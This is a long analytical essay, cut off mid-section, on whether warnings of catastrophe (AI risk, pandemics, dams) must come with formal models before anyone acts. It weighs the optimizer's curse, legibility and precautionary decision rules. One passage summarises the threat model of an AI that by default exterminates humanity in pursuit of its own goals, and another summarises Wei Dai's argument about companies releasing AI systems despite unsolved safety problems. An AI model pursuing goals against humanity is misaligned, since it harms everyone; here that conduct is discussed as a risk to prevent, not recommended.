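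Finally, Cowen might mean that we should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander answered that people without proof still have to make a best guess, usually from base rates. Without evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes it doesn't, because most things don't.

Alexander is right that uncertainty does not make a danger small, but wrong that anyone in total ignorance about a statement should give it 50%. If we knew nothing about the starship, we would then have to give 50% each to its killing us, ignoring us and trading with us, which adds up to 150%. His own estimate of 33% for AI came from thinking about the question at length, not from ignorance.

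Cowen's argument is strongest against detailed stories and high figures. He complained of arguments in nine parts. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all nine hold is 39%. At 80% a step, it is 13%. Someone who finds every step convincing can still be far too confident in the conclusion. Cowen's point about imagination also matters. If doom is easy to describe, people will describe it whether or not it is coming, so a vivid warning is weak evidence by the same test as a missing model.

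Cowen thinks many particular things would have to happen for humanity to go extinct. Yudkowsky, as Palladium summarises him, thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity in pursuit of its own goals, unless people solve an extremely difficult research problem on the first try. On that view, survival is the outcome that requires many particular things to happen. Uncertainty about the details can't settle this disagreement, because each side thinks it counts against the other.

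Cowen did not quite conclude in his post that all would be well, either. He supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. He recommended going ahead with AI partly because he thought the world was leaving a long period of stability whatever anyone did, and that if America waited, China might develop it first. Those arguments could justify building AI even at a substantial risk, but they give no reason to think the risk is small.

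### Chimpanzees and ground sloths

One commenter answered Cowen's challenge by imagining someone ten million years ago asking for a mathematical model, tested against data, of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. There was no trend of apes killing more sloths. A forecaster could have offered only a speculative story in which the apes' descendants invent weapons.

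The details need a small correction, because chimpanzees did not exist yet. DeLong, in *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, describes a Kenyan ape from about that time that was close to the last common ancestor of gorillas, chimpanzees and humans. Its remains are part of a jaw with three molars, plus eleven loose teeth. The ending is real, though, as almost 90% of sloth species, including every ground sloth, died out around 10,000 years ago, according to BioMed Central. People arrived in the Americas at about the same time, and many suspect a connection.

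The example shows that a real danger can be impossible to model in advance. But P(no model | danger real) and P(no model | danger not real) were both practically 1, so their ratio was too. An observer of that period could have told equally good stories about the ancestors of elephants, dolphins or parrots taking over, and had no model of those either. We remember the ape because we know its takeover happened. An observer who imagined a thousand such takeovers and gave each a 5% chance would have expected about fifty to happen.

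So the example can't support a particular warning, because it would support all thousand equally. It does show that the observer's lack of a model was no reason to lower her estimate for the ape, though that estimate should have been tiny to begin with. A higher estimate for AI needs a reason that the sloths' observer did not have. One possible reason is that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, and researchers can examine each version as it appears.

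### A century of failed predictions

The thousand takeovers also suggest the best argument for Cowen's demand. People can invent catastrophes without limit. If there were a thousand independent ones, each with a 1% chance of happening this century, the chance of escaping them all would be about 1 in 23,000. Most imaginable catastrophes must therefore be much less likely than 1%, and society can't investigate them all, let alone act on them. False alarms waste money and erode trust, as the American government found in 1976 when it vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. A catastrophe that someone invents in a minute can take months to model, so demanding a model at least discourages people who aren't serious.

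The record of past warnings also supports the critic. Landau-Taylor starts it after the First World War, when writers and statesmen across the West came to believe that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. In the 1950s people feared that "cobalt bombs" would make the whole planet radioactive, but nobody built one, and fallout spreads too unevenly to do that. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation within a decade. Fears of exhausted resources, lethal pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot for human life followed. Landau-Taylor finds that people wait twenty or thirty years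 for a predicted apocalypse and then gradually lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the prediction. He thinks the recurring mistake is to show that a disaster is possible in principle and then assume that it is close.

That makes seven failed predictions, and what they show depends on how confident the predictors were. If each disaster had an 80% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen was about 1 in 78,000. If each had a 10% chance, it was 48%. The record is therefore a strong reason to distrust people who confidently predict disaster, but hardly any reason to dismiss a warning that puts the chance at 10%.

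Several of the seven are also poor tests. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so nobody has seen what one would do to the climate. Global warming is still under way. Pollution fell partly because governments forced industry to clean up, and a warning was not a false alarm if people then removed the danger.

Landau-Taylor's list of failures includes two warnings that had formal models, *The Limits to Growth* and nuclear winter, which is awkward for anyone who wants a formal model in particular. He complains that graphs and calculations impress readers who never ask where the numbers came from. Before he believes the next prophecy, he wants a complete argument that skips no steps. This is the weakest version of the demand, and it doesn't require equations.

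Someone on Astral Codex Ten asked whether people who warn about AI would look foolish if nothing had happened in ten years. In their defense, another reader compared them to a father whose child plays Russian roulette once. The father is right to object even though the child will probably survive.

The father, however, will be there to see the result either way. With predictions of extinction, people can only ever examine the ones that failed, whether the risk was large or small. Physicists overlooked this problem with the Brookhaven collider. People dispute how far it weakens the evidence. Someone who has survived fifty rounds of Russian roulette would normally conclude that the gun is empty, since the chance of surviving that many with a loaded gun is about 1 in 9,000. Defenders of the survivorship argument answer that only a survivor could draw that conclusion.

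The reply applies only to extinction. Billions of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, or the exhaustion of mines and poisoning of rivers, and could have confirmed that they happened, so those failed predictions count in full. Smaller disasters also provide evidence about the risk of extinction. If technology had been exposing humanity to large risks of extinction for a century, we might expect at least one disaster to have killed a tenth of the world's population, and the survivors could have recorded it.

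## Whether the demand favours risks that are easy to model

A government can act on only some of the warnings it receives. If it considers only those that come with a formal model, it favours dangers that are easy to model, and a danger can be easy to model without being important.

Risks that are easier to model are, to some extent, also the more important ones. People put money and talent into modelling dangers they take seriously, and many warnings lack a model because they have no basis. But a danger can be hard to model for reasons that don't make it any less serious.

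Insurers can price car crashes because drivers have millions of them every year, but there is no such record for a disaster that has never happened. Since the worst disasters are also the rarest, a demand for a model fitted to data is hardest to meet for the largest dangers. Sometimes the events did happen but nobody counted them. Opponents are also hard to model because they adapt. A terrorist who learns which airports are well defended will go elsewhere, whereas a seismologist's paper has no effect on earthquakes. Ordinary people react too, and may reduce the danger of an epidemic by staying at home or make a bank failure more likely by all withdrawing their savings at once.

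A disaster that can happen in many ways is also hard to model. Suppose there are twenty independent ways, each with a 1% chance, so the chance of at least one happening is about 18%. A modeller who has data on only three of them will report 3%, and readers may take that for the whole risk. Similarly, the UN's climate panel left rapid ice-sheet loss out of its 2007 sea-level projections because scientists could not yet model it well.

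### What the foresters could count

The idea of a legible risk comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied what governments see clearly and what they miss. For Scott, a place is legible when an outsider can identify and count what is in it. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), an essay summarising his book *Seeing Like a State*, gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells the locals where the road goes, but several other towns nearby also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name, Route 77.

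His main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where the rulers wanted to know how much revenue their forests could yield each year. Foresters sorted trees into five sizes, used the geometry of cones to estimate the timber in each, counted the trees in a sample area and made assumptions about growth. They then planned the largest harvest they thought they could sustain. The plan left out most of the forest's plants and animals, and the fodder, thatch, nuts and kindling that villagers got from it.

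Foresters then replanted the forests to make them easier to count, with spruce or pine of a single age in straight rows. For nearly a century the yields were steady and cheap. But the new forests were much more vulnerable to storms and disease. The foresters had considered only timber, and they cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, which removed much of the life that builds soil. Once the trees had used up the soil that the old forest had built, growth fell steeply and the forests produced less timber.

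Scott also describes a French tax on doors and windows. Officials used the number of openings to estimate the size of a house, so peasants built houses with as few as possible. The officials could make up the lost revenue by raising the rate, but according to Scott the effects on rural health lasted for more than a century.

Scott chose these cases as warnings, but illegibility has its own dangers. The economist Brad DeLong replied in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) with a case from the late Roman Empire. The landlord Flavius Apion's hired men beat up tenants who displeased him, and the emperor could do little about it because he could not see what was happening in the countryside. Illegibility protected Apion more than it protected his tenants. It can also protect someone who issues a warning. The warning may be obscure because experts haven't yet learned to measure the danger,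 or because the person giving it would lose the argument if it were clear.

### Hard methods and soft questions

Researchers do some of this sorting before a warning reaches a government. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), the economist George Akerlof argued that his profession rewards "hard" work over "soft" work, and so ignores important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. He wanted journals and promotion committees to tolerate a wider range of methods. The Big Push, which economists neglected for decades because they could not put it into equations, fits his description.

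Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, apply the argument to long-term dangers. By hardness they mean a preference for mathematics over words, statistics over interviews, and proof of cause over description. Most academic economists prove something about a general mechanism, use past data to estimate the effect of one thing on another, or fit a model to a particular part of the economy. Someone who asks how governments should prepare for AI that rapidly improves itself would have to combine recent evidence, expert forecasts and argument, and would struggle to publish the result in a leading journal. Studying automation and jobs, where there are decades of data, is better for an economist's career.

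The same preference can affect what goes into a model. In Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, the damage to the world economy is

*D* = αΔ*T*²

where Δ*T* is the warming since preindustrial times and α is 0.00236. Warming of 3°C therefore costs 2.1% of output, and 6°C costs 8.5%. The equation is convenient, but it treats α as certain and leaves no room for a small chance of extreme damage. Noy and Noy blame the omission on hardness. Nobody can estimate such chances from past data, and economists were unwilling to use expert forecasts instead. In effect, the model puts the chance of extreme damage at zero. Martin Weitzman, an economist who did study catastrophic climate change, objected in 2009 to the idea that small and imprecise probabilities should be "set precisely to 0".

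Hard standards have benefits. Noy and Noy grant that economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, and unusually precise in stating their mechanisms. They object that the profession applies the standards too rigidly, and many economists agree. In a survey they cite (Andre and Falk, 2021), a majority wanted more research on important questions even if the evidence about causes was weaker. A preference can survive in a profession even when most members want to relax it, because researchers may choose the projects they expect their colleagues to like (*What's Worth Knowing*, 2025).

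Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and former economics professor, argued in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that economists neglect human extinction because their tools suit small changes and risks they can price.

### The cost of ignoring unmodelled warnings

Suppose a government has good models of two dangers, with expected losses of £5 billion and £3 billion. It has also received ten warnings without models. Nine are false alarms and one concerns a real danger with an expected loss of £20 billion, but nobody can tell which. A precaution against any of the twelve costs £*c* billion and removes the whole loss. The government gains £(8 − 2*c*) billion if it acts only on the modelled dangers, and £(28 − 12*c*) billion if it acts on all twelve.

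When each precaution costs 1, the strict policy of heeding only the modelled dangers gains 6, while heeding every warning gains 16. When the cost is 2, both policies gain 4. At 2.5, the strict policy gains 3 and heeding every warning loses 2. The strict policy therefore does better only when the cost, *c*, is above 2, the average expected loss across the ten unmodelled warnings.

That average depends mostly on how many of the warnings are empty. If there were 99 empty warnings for each real one, the average would fall to 0.2, and the government should ignore them all unless precautions were very cheap. The example also favours people who want to heed every warning, because it assumes the government knows that one warning is real and how much is at stake. In practice the figure of 20 would be a guess, and the critic wants a model because such guesses are unreliable.

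### The opposite bias

People who rank dangers by guesswork also introduce a bias. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*, gives the example of two threats. Threat A has a true probability of 0.25%, but researchers estimate it at 2%. Threat B has a true probability of 1%, and they estimate it at 1.1%. Threat A ranks first only because they overestimated it so much. Larger errors move threats further up or down the list, so the threats at the top tend to be ones that people know little about. This is called the optimizer's curse.

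To see how large this effect might be, titotal wrote a simulation with 100 invented threats. The program gave each threat a true probability, with high probabilities much rarer than low ones, and then multiplied it by a random error to get the researcher's estimate. About two thirds of the estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth, but the highest was typically 60,000 times too high. In another version, half the threats were "grounded", with errors usually within a factor of 10, and half "speculative", with errors usually within a factor of 100. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

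The figure of 60,000 depends on assumptions that nobody can check. With titotal's settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand. An estimate of 5% is therefore almost certain to be far too high in the simulation, even if there would be good evidence for it in real life. titotal thinks the argument is most likely to fail because of the assumed spread of true probabilities, and that serious threats are worth preventing even if they wouldn't kill everyone. But the curse itself requires only that people rank estimates that contain errors.

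The curse seems to count against bgarfinkel's view that a person can reasonably keep a 10% estimate for a danger she can't analyse. A reader of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* also thought 10% was too high a starting estimate for a frightening idea. If closer study would lower the estimate to 1% for 99 in 100 such ideas and raise it to 100% for the other, the starting estimate should be only about 2%.

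But bgarfinkel's view is compatible with the optimizer's curse. Someone who has already allowed for how often frightening ideas come to nothing can keep her estimate until she learns more, but someone reporting a first impression should lower hers, especially where she knows least. A critic who ignores every danger that lacks a formal model also corrects for the curse, but by lowering all of those estimates to zero.

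### Solving only the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) applies the idea of legibility to AI companies. Dai assumes that company leaders and governments will hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, such as a willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons, but not because of a problem too obscure for them to notice or understand. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason for delay and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

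Suppose the visible problems would take six years to solve and the obscure ones eight. Leaders would then release the system two years too early. If extra researchers solved the visible problems in three years, leaders would release it five years too early. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do more harm than good, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

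Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay a release. That is true, but if there are few such problems, Dai's own remedy becomes less useful too, because showing leaders more problems won't stop those who ignore the ones they can already see.

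Dai also mentions an argument from the researcher Paul Christiano that people may need to solve problems in current systems to learn the skills for harder problems. One reader suggested that the visible problems may be the important ones, and that Dai's advice would then draw scarce talent away from urgent work. The same reader asked for examples of illegible problems. Dai had left them out of the post, expecting most people to fail to understand an example or dismiss it as unreal, but later published a list.

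A formal model would help with only some of this obscurity. Another reader listed four reasons why people may overlook a problem: it affects only future systems, it takes a long chain of reasoning to grasp, it conflicts with a mistaken assumption, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. Equations can shorten a chain of reasoning or expose an assumption, but they rarely make a problem less emotionally or politically inconvenient.

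### What a warning can offer without a model

Dai may be right that readers would dismiss the examples, but a crank could say the same. If obscurity counted in a warning's favour, nobody could reject one. People who warn of a danger they can't model should therefore make it as legible as they can by other means.

A forester in Saxony in 1800 might suspect that the new plantations will fail. The official tables predict steady yields, and the forester has no competing model but can still give the argument in steps. Fallen leaves and dead wood turn into soil, and foresters are clearing them away. The trees are living on soil that the old forest built up, so later plantings will grow more slowly than the first. A critic can then dispute a particular step, perhaps by digging to check the soil. The forester can also state the assumptions, for example that nothing else replaces the soil and that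 nobody will add fertiliser.

An analogy may also help, if the forester says where it fails. A field loses its fertility when a farmer grows wheat on it every year. But foresters fell a tree only after several decades, so a forest should decline much more slowly than a field, and a few good decades would not refute the warning.

The forester can then name an early sign. If the argument is right, trees in the second planting should be shorter than trees in the first were at the same age. Anyone with a measuring pole could check this long before the forest failed, and if the trees were just as tall, the warning would lose most of its force. Such a sign would satisfy Andreessen, who wanted a testable hypothesis, though perhaps not Cowen. It is also the hardest of these things to supply for an empty warning, because someone who can set out a bad argument in clear steps still can't make the second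 planting grow slowly.

The government could also ask other experts. In a Delphi survey, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and then revise their answers. The organisers can test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Economists generally exclude Delphi surveys from their evidence, but Noy and Noy argue that when people know very little about an important question, they can learn a lot from even weak evidence.

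Expert judgement is least reliable where there is no precedent. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey that asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Discussion may not narrow the range. In a forecasting tournament that titotal cites, participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. An average of such answers is of little use, and the experts' reasons are more useful because they can show which step of the argument people disagree about.

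Even an imperfect review of this kind could help the government with its ten unmodelled warnings. Suppose that examining each warning costs 0.2, each precaution costs 3, and the examiners reject six of the nine empty warnings. The government then gains 8 by acting on the two modelled dangers and the four remaining warnings. It would gain 2 under the strict policy of acting only on the modelled dangers, and lose 8 by acting on everything. The examiners might also reject the real warning, but with these numbers the review is still better than the strict policy if they have at least a 65% chance of keeping it.

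## When to act before a model exists

A warning that passes such a review still has no model, and somebody must decide whether it is likely enough to act on. According to Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities because nobody could quantify the risk. It avoided the question and in effect treated the risk as zero, as Nordhaus's climate model did with extreme damage.

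### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of safety the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before they set off the first bomb, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question.

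Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Her example was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter statistical test produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Researchers can reduce both only with a better experiment, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, a study can't detect a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred.

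Even counting the tumours required judgement. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer, and a regulator who sees only the totals won't know she did so. Formal models involve similar choices. A modeller who omits a process because she can't estimate it has accepted a higher chance of missing a real danger, even if she doesn't think of it that way.

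The usual objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. The reply is weak, because the scientist can also report how unsure she is of the figure. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Whoever is right, someone has to decide whether to act on the reported probability, and that person can't avoid weighing the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act when it was needed.

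### The probability that justifies a precaution

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam may fail. Lowering the reservoir would cost £1 million in lost electricity and remove the danger. A flood would cost £200 million. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *L* the loss and *p* the probability that the dam is failing. Lowering the reservoir costs *C* whatever the truth is, and leaving it full costs *pL* on average. The owner should therefore prefer lowering it to doing nothing if

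*p* > *C* / *L*

which here is 0.5%. At exactly that probability, 199 out of 200 such precautions would be false alarms, and owners who took them would still break even in the long run. So a long record of false alarms doesn't by itself show that people were wrong to act.

The owner doesn't need an exact probability to use the formula. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends a version of this reasoning called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range they fall. Similarly, the owner would have had enough reason to prefer lowering the reservoir to doing nothing if the engineers could say only that the dam's chance of failing was between 1% and 5%, but not if their range was 0.1% to 5%.

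For some dangers, people can't agree on even a range of probabilities. Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, sees no good basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds the losses from a wrong decision just as hard to estimate, because a general-purpose AI model has so many uses that nobody can credibly say how much would be lost by wrongly restricting it or wrongly permitting it. The formula can't supply these numbers, but two people can use it to find out whether they disagree about the danger or about how much would be lost by avoiding it.

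It also treats a loss of £200 million as exactly 200 times as bad as a loss of £1 million. A town that could never recover from a flood would reasonably act at a probability below 0.5%.

### What waiting costs

A critic may accept all this and still want a model of the dam before the owner spends anything. In regulatory guidance in force until 2023, the US government told agencies that were short of data to consider deferring a decision, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein adds that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes its cost hard to calculate. In an invented case, however, that cost is easy to calculate.

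Say that the best estimate is a 2% chance that the dam is failing. In millions of pounds, lowering the reservoir now costs 1, and never lowering it costs 0.02 × 200 = 4 on average. The owner could instead commission a model that will show for certain whether the dam is failing, and lower the reservoir only if it is. Let *h* be the chance that a failing dam passes the point where anyone can save it before the model is ready. Leaving aside the price of the model, waiting costs on average

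0.02 × *h* × 200 + 0.02 × (1 − *h*) × 1 = 4*h* + 0.02(1 − *h*)

The first term covers floods that come too soon, and the second covers lowering the reservoir in time. The total is less than 1 only if *h* is below about 25%. If a failing dam had a 5% chance each year of passing the point of no return, the owner could wait five years for the model but not six.

Changing one assumption at a time can move this limit a long way.

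| Change to the example | Average cost of acting now | Waiting is cheaper if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% |
| The dam has a 10% chance of failing, not 2% | 1 | 4.5% |
| Lowering the reservoir works only half the time | 3 | 49% |
| The owner saves 80% of the cost if a model clears the dam | 0.22 | 5% |

If the precaution works only half the time, acting now costs the owner 1 plus half of the expected flood damage. The flood probability needed to justify the precaution rises from 0.5% to 1%. The owner also loses less by waiting, because the protection they go without is weaker.

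Real models are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the model would rate one in four failing dams as safe. An owner who relied on it would do slightly worse by waiting for it than by acting now, even if the dam were certain to hold in the meantime. A model that misses real dangers can therefore do as much harm as one that arrives late.

The model may never arrive, perhaps because the builders lost the drawings. In that case, an owner who insists on one never acts and faces the full expected cost of 4. If *h* is 10%, waiting makes sense for this owner only if the model has at least an 84% chance of arriving. If the owner instead sets a deadline and will lower the reservoir if no model has arrived by then, the chance needs to be only 41%. The deadline helps because most of the expected cost of waiting came from never acting if the model didn't arrive.

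### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about the natural environment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land in each of two periods. The land cannot be restored once it is developed. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what each use is worth.

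Suppose a ski resort would be worth 10 more than the wilderness in the first period. In the second it would be worth either 60 more or 50 less, with equal chances, which is 5 more on average. A planner who considers only averages builds at once and expects to gain 10 + 5 = 15. A planner who waits gives up the first 10 but builds later only if the news is good. She expects to gain half of 60, or 30, so waiting is better. If *B* is the resort's advantage in the second period and E stands for the average, the option value is

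E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0) = 30 − 5 = 25

The first term is what she expects if she can choose after learning *B*, and the second is what she expects if she must choose based on the average. The difference is never negative. But Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the planner learns something by waiting.

Critics and worriers can both appeal to option value. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that two kinds of irreversibility pull in opposite directions. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favours cutting emissions early. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than feared, which favours waiting. The owner of the dam can refill a reservoir but can't easily rebuild a demolished dam, so demolition needs a much stronger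 case than draining. When the owner can stop early and save most of the money, even a small chance of being too late justifies acting now, as the last row of the table shows.

Economists have built formal models to find out which irreversibility matters more for the climate. In Pindyck's review, the studies that left out catastrophe generally favoured cutting emissions slowly, because money spent on cuts was harder to recover than time lost by waiting. Those that included a catastrophe could favour earlier and stricter cuts, but only if pollution strongly affected its likelihood. In one model by Clarke and Reed, pollution does not affect the likelihood of catastrophe, so the best policy is to pollute more now and enjoy the time that remains. Pindyck noted that the studies with catastrophes had mostly assumed them rather than inferred them from evidence. In 2006, policymakers had plenty of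 formal models but no agreed answer from them about how fast to act.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two influential versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further, calling for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

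The Rio version rules out demanding certainty before acting, but it still requires precautions to be cost-effective. The Wingspread version reverses Cowen's demand by requiring the developer to supply the evidence, as AI developers do when they write a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. For example, lowering a reservoir too quickly can make its banks slide, and replacing its electricity may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, worry about whatever comes easily to mind, and assume that nature is benign.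 Some also invoke the principle out of self-interest, as European farmers do against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly treats regulation as a technology with harms of its own.

The formula can account for this objection. If the precaution has its own chance *s* of causing an equally bad disaster, the probability needed to justify it rises from *C*/*L* to *C*/*L* + *s*. If lowering the reservoir has a 1% chance of causing an equal flood, the threshold is 1.5%, so a warning of a 2% chance of disaster still justifies lowering it. If lowering it has a 2% chance of causing such a flood, the threshold is 2.5%, and the same warning is no longer enough. Sunstein's objection therefore refutes a rule that counts only the risks of a new activity, but many particular precautions can still be justified.

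Defenders of the principle have two good replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The economist Alan Randall argued that Sunstein had attacked an unusual version, since most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel found that governments have repeatedly responded too late to real dangers, whereas many supposed cases of excessive caution involved no rules at all or mild ones, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel thinks the cause is political, because an influential industry gains immediately from delay while the harm is uncertain or far away. If he is right, demanding a model first reinforces a bias that governments already have. His record may understate the harm done by caution, though, because patients who would have benefited from a medicine that no company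 dared to develop can't be counted the way deaths from asbestos can.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities. He would avoid the option with the worst possible outcome, but only if that outcome is unacceptable and realistic, and the chooser cares little about the extra gain from taking the risk. In his example, one option either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second without asking for the odds.

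In his 2024 article, Sunstein answers that people usually care a great deal about what they would give up. For instance, avoiding every worst case from AI would mean losing large gains in health and wealth. He also notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two standard examples of dangers that call for a rule of avoiding the worst case, now look badly out of date. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people would lose by avoiding it. These are rough versions of *L* and *C*, which regulators can often estimate without knowing *p*.

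### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

As *L* grows, the probability needed to justify a precaution shrinks towards zero, so anyone who describes a big enough disaster can seem to justify any precaution. Philosophers call an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. Even if you think there is only a one in a billion chance that he will keep his promise, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives on average. If you still refuse, the mugger can name a bigger number. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a theorem about extreme climate losses that raises a related difficulty.

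One proposed limit is to ignore any probability below a certain level. Douglas reports that American regulators did something similar with chemicals that damage DNA, accepting a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. A cut-off works badly if people apply it to each danger separately. A government that ignored a thousand independent dangers, each with a probability of one in two million, would be ignoring a total risk of about one in 2,000.

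Gardiner limits consideration to credible threats. The philosopher David Resnik similarly asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent or a good fit with what people already know. An engineer who has found water seeping through a dam has such an argument, but the mugger doesn't. Resnik's requirement amounts to asking for a causal mechanism, the weakest version of the demand for a model. It rules out fantasies but not all tiny probabilities, because Resnik allows that a plausible threat can still be almost certain not to happen.

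The remaining claims can often be matched with opposite ones. Perhaps the mugger will save a trillion lives if you pay, but perhaps someone else will do so if you refuse. Without evidence for either claim, you have no reason to act on the first. It also seems reasonable to believe a claim less the larger it is. A mugger who raises the offer from a trillion lives to a quadrillion gives no new evidence, and if the claim becomes a thousand times less likely, the expected number of lives saved stays the same. No general proof shows that probabilities fall this fast, but people can't reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so a policy that depends on the difference has very little support.

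A useful check is to make *L* much smaller and see whether the case for acting still holds. If the flood would cost £100 million instead of £200 million, the threshold for lowering the reservoir rises to 1%, and a 2% warning still exceeds it. The case also holds for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent and asks for a moderately expensive precaution. A critic may be right that she invented that figure, but this objection is about her evidence and would apply to a small disaster too.

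### When it is fair to ask for the model first

A model is worth waiting for only if it could change what people do. In the original example, a model that showed the dam to be sound would save the owner £1 million. But a toy model that could at best reduce the estimate from 2% to 1% would make no difference, because the owner would lower the reservoir at any estimate above 0.5%. A critic who demands a model should therefore be able to say which result would move the estimate across the threshold, and why people should trust the result enough to move it that far.

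The model also has to be finished while the precaution can still work, which requires somebody to be building it with enough data and money. The combined chance that the model comes too late or wrongly indicates safety must stay below a limit, which is about 25% in the original example. The limit is higher for precautions that are expensive, ineffective or hard to reverse, so critics have a better case for demanding a model before anyone takes them.

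The owner can also take small steps while waiting. Lowering the water by a metre and installing gauges would reduce the chance of acting too late and supply data for the model. Kaivanto describes a middle range in which regulators wait and monitor a technology, and suggests supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, to learn what the two kinds of error would cost. He considers general-purpose AI models a poor fit for such trials, for the same reason their costs are hard to estimate.

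Critics need evidence too, because the cost of a precaution is itself a forecast. Someone who rejects a warning because it lacks a model shouldn't accept a prediction of economic ruin that also lacks one. Critics should also state in advance what would count as a model, when the wait ends and what happens if there is still no model by then. The bettors on Cowen's challenge had no such terms. If there is no deadline and nobody is working on the model, demanding one amounts to deciding never to act, which in the case of the dam costs four times as much on average as lowering the reservoir today.

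## Pandemics: early warnings, epidemic models and the dispute over masks

The COVID models that Cowen offered as an example to people worried about AI descend from equations that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. Epidemiologists had a good general model of the danger long before the virus appeared, but they and their critics still spent much of 2020 arguing over what someone had to show before governments acted.

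### What the equations predict

The SIR model divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*), and recovered or dead (*R*). People move from the first group to the second and then to the third:

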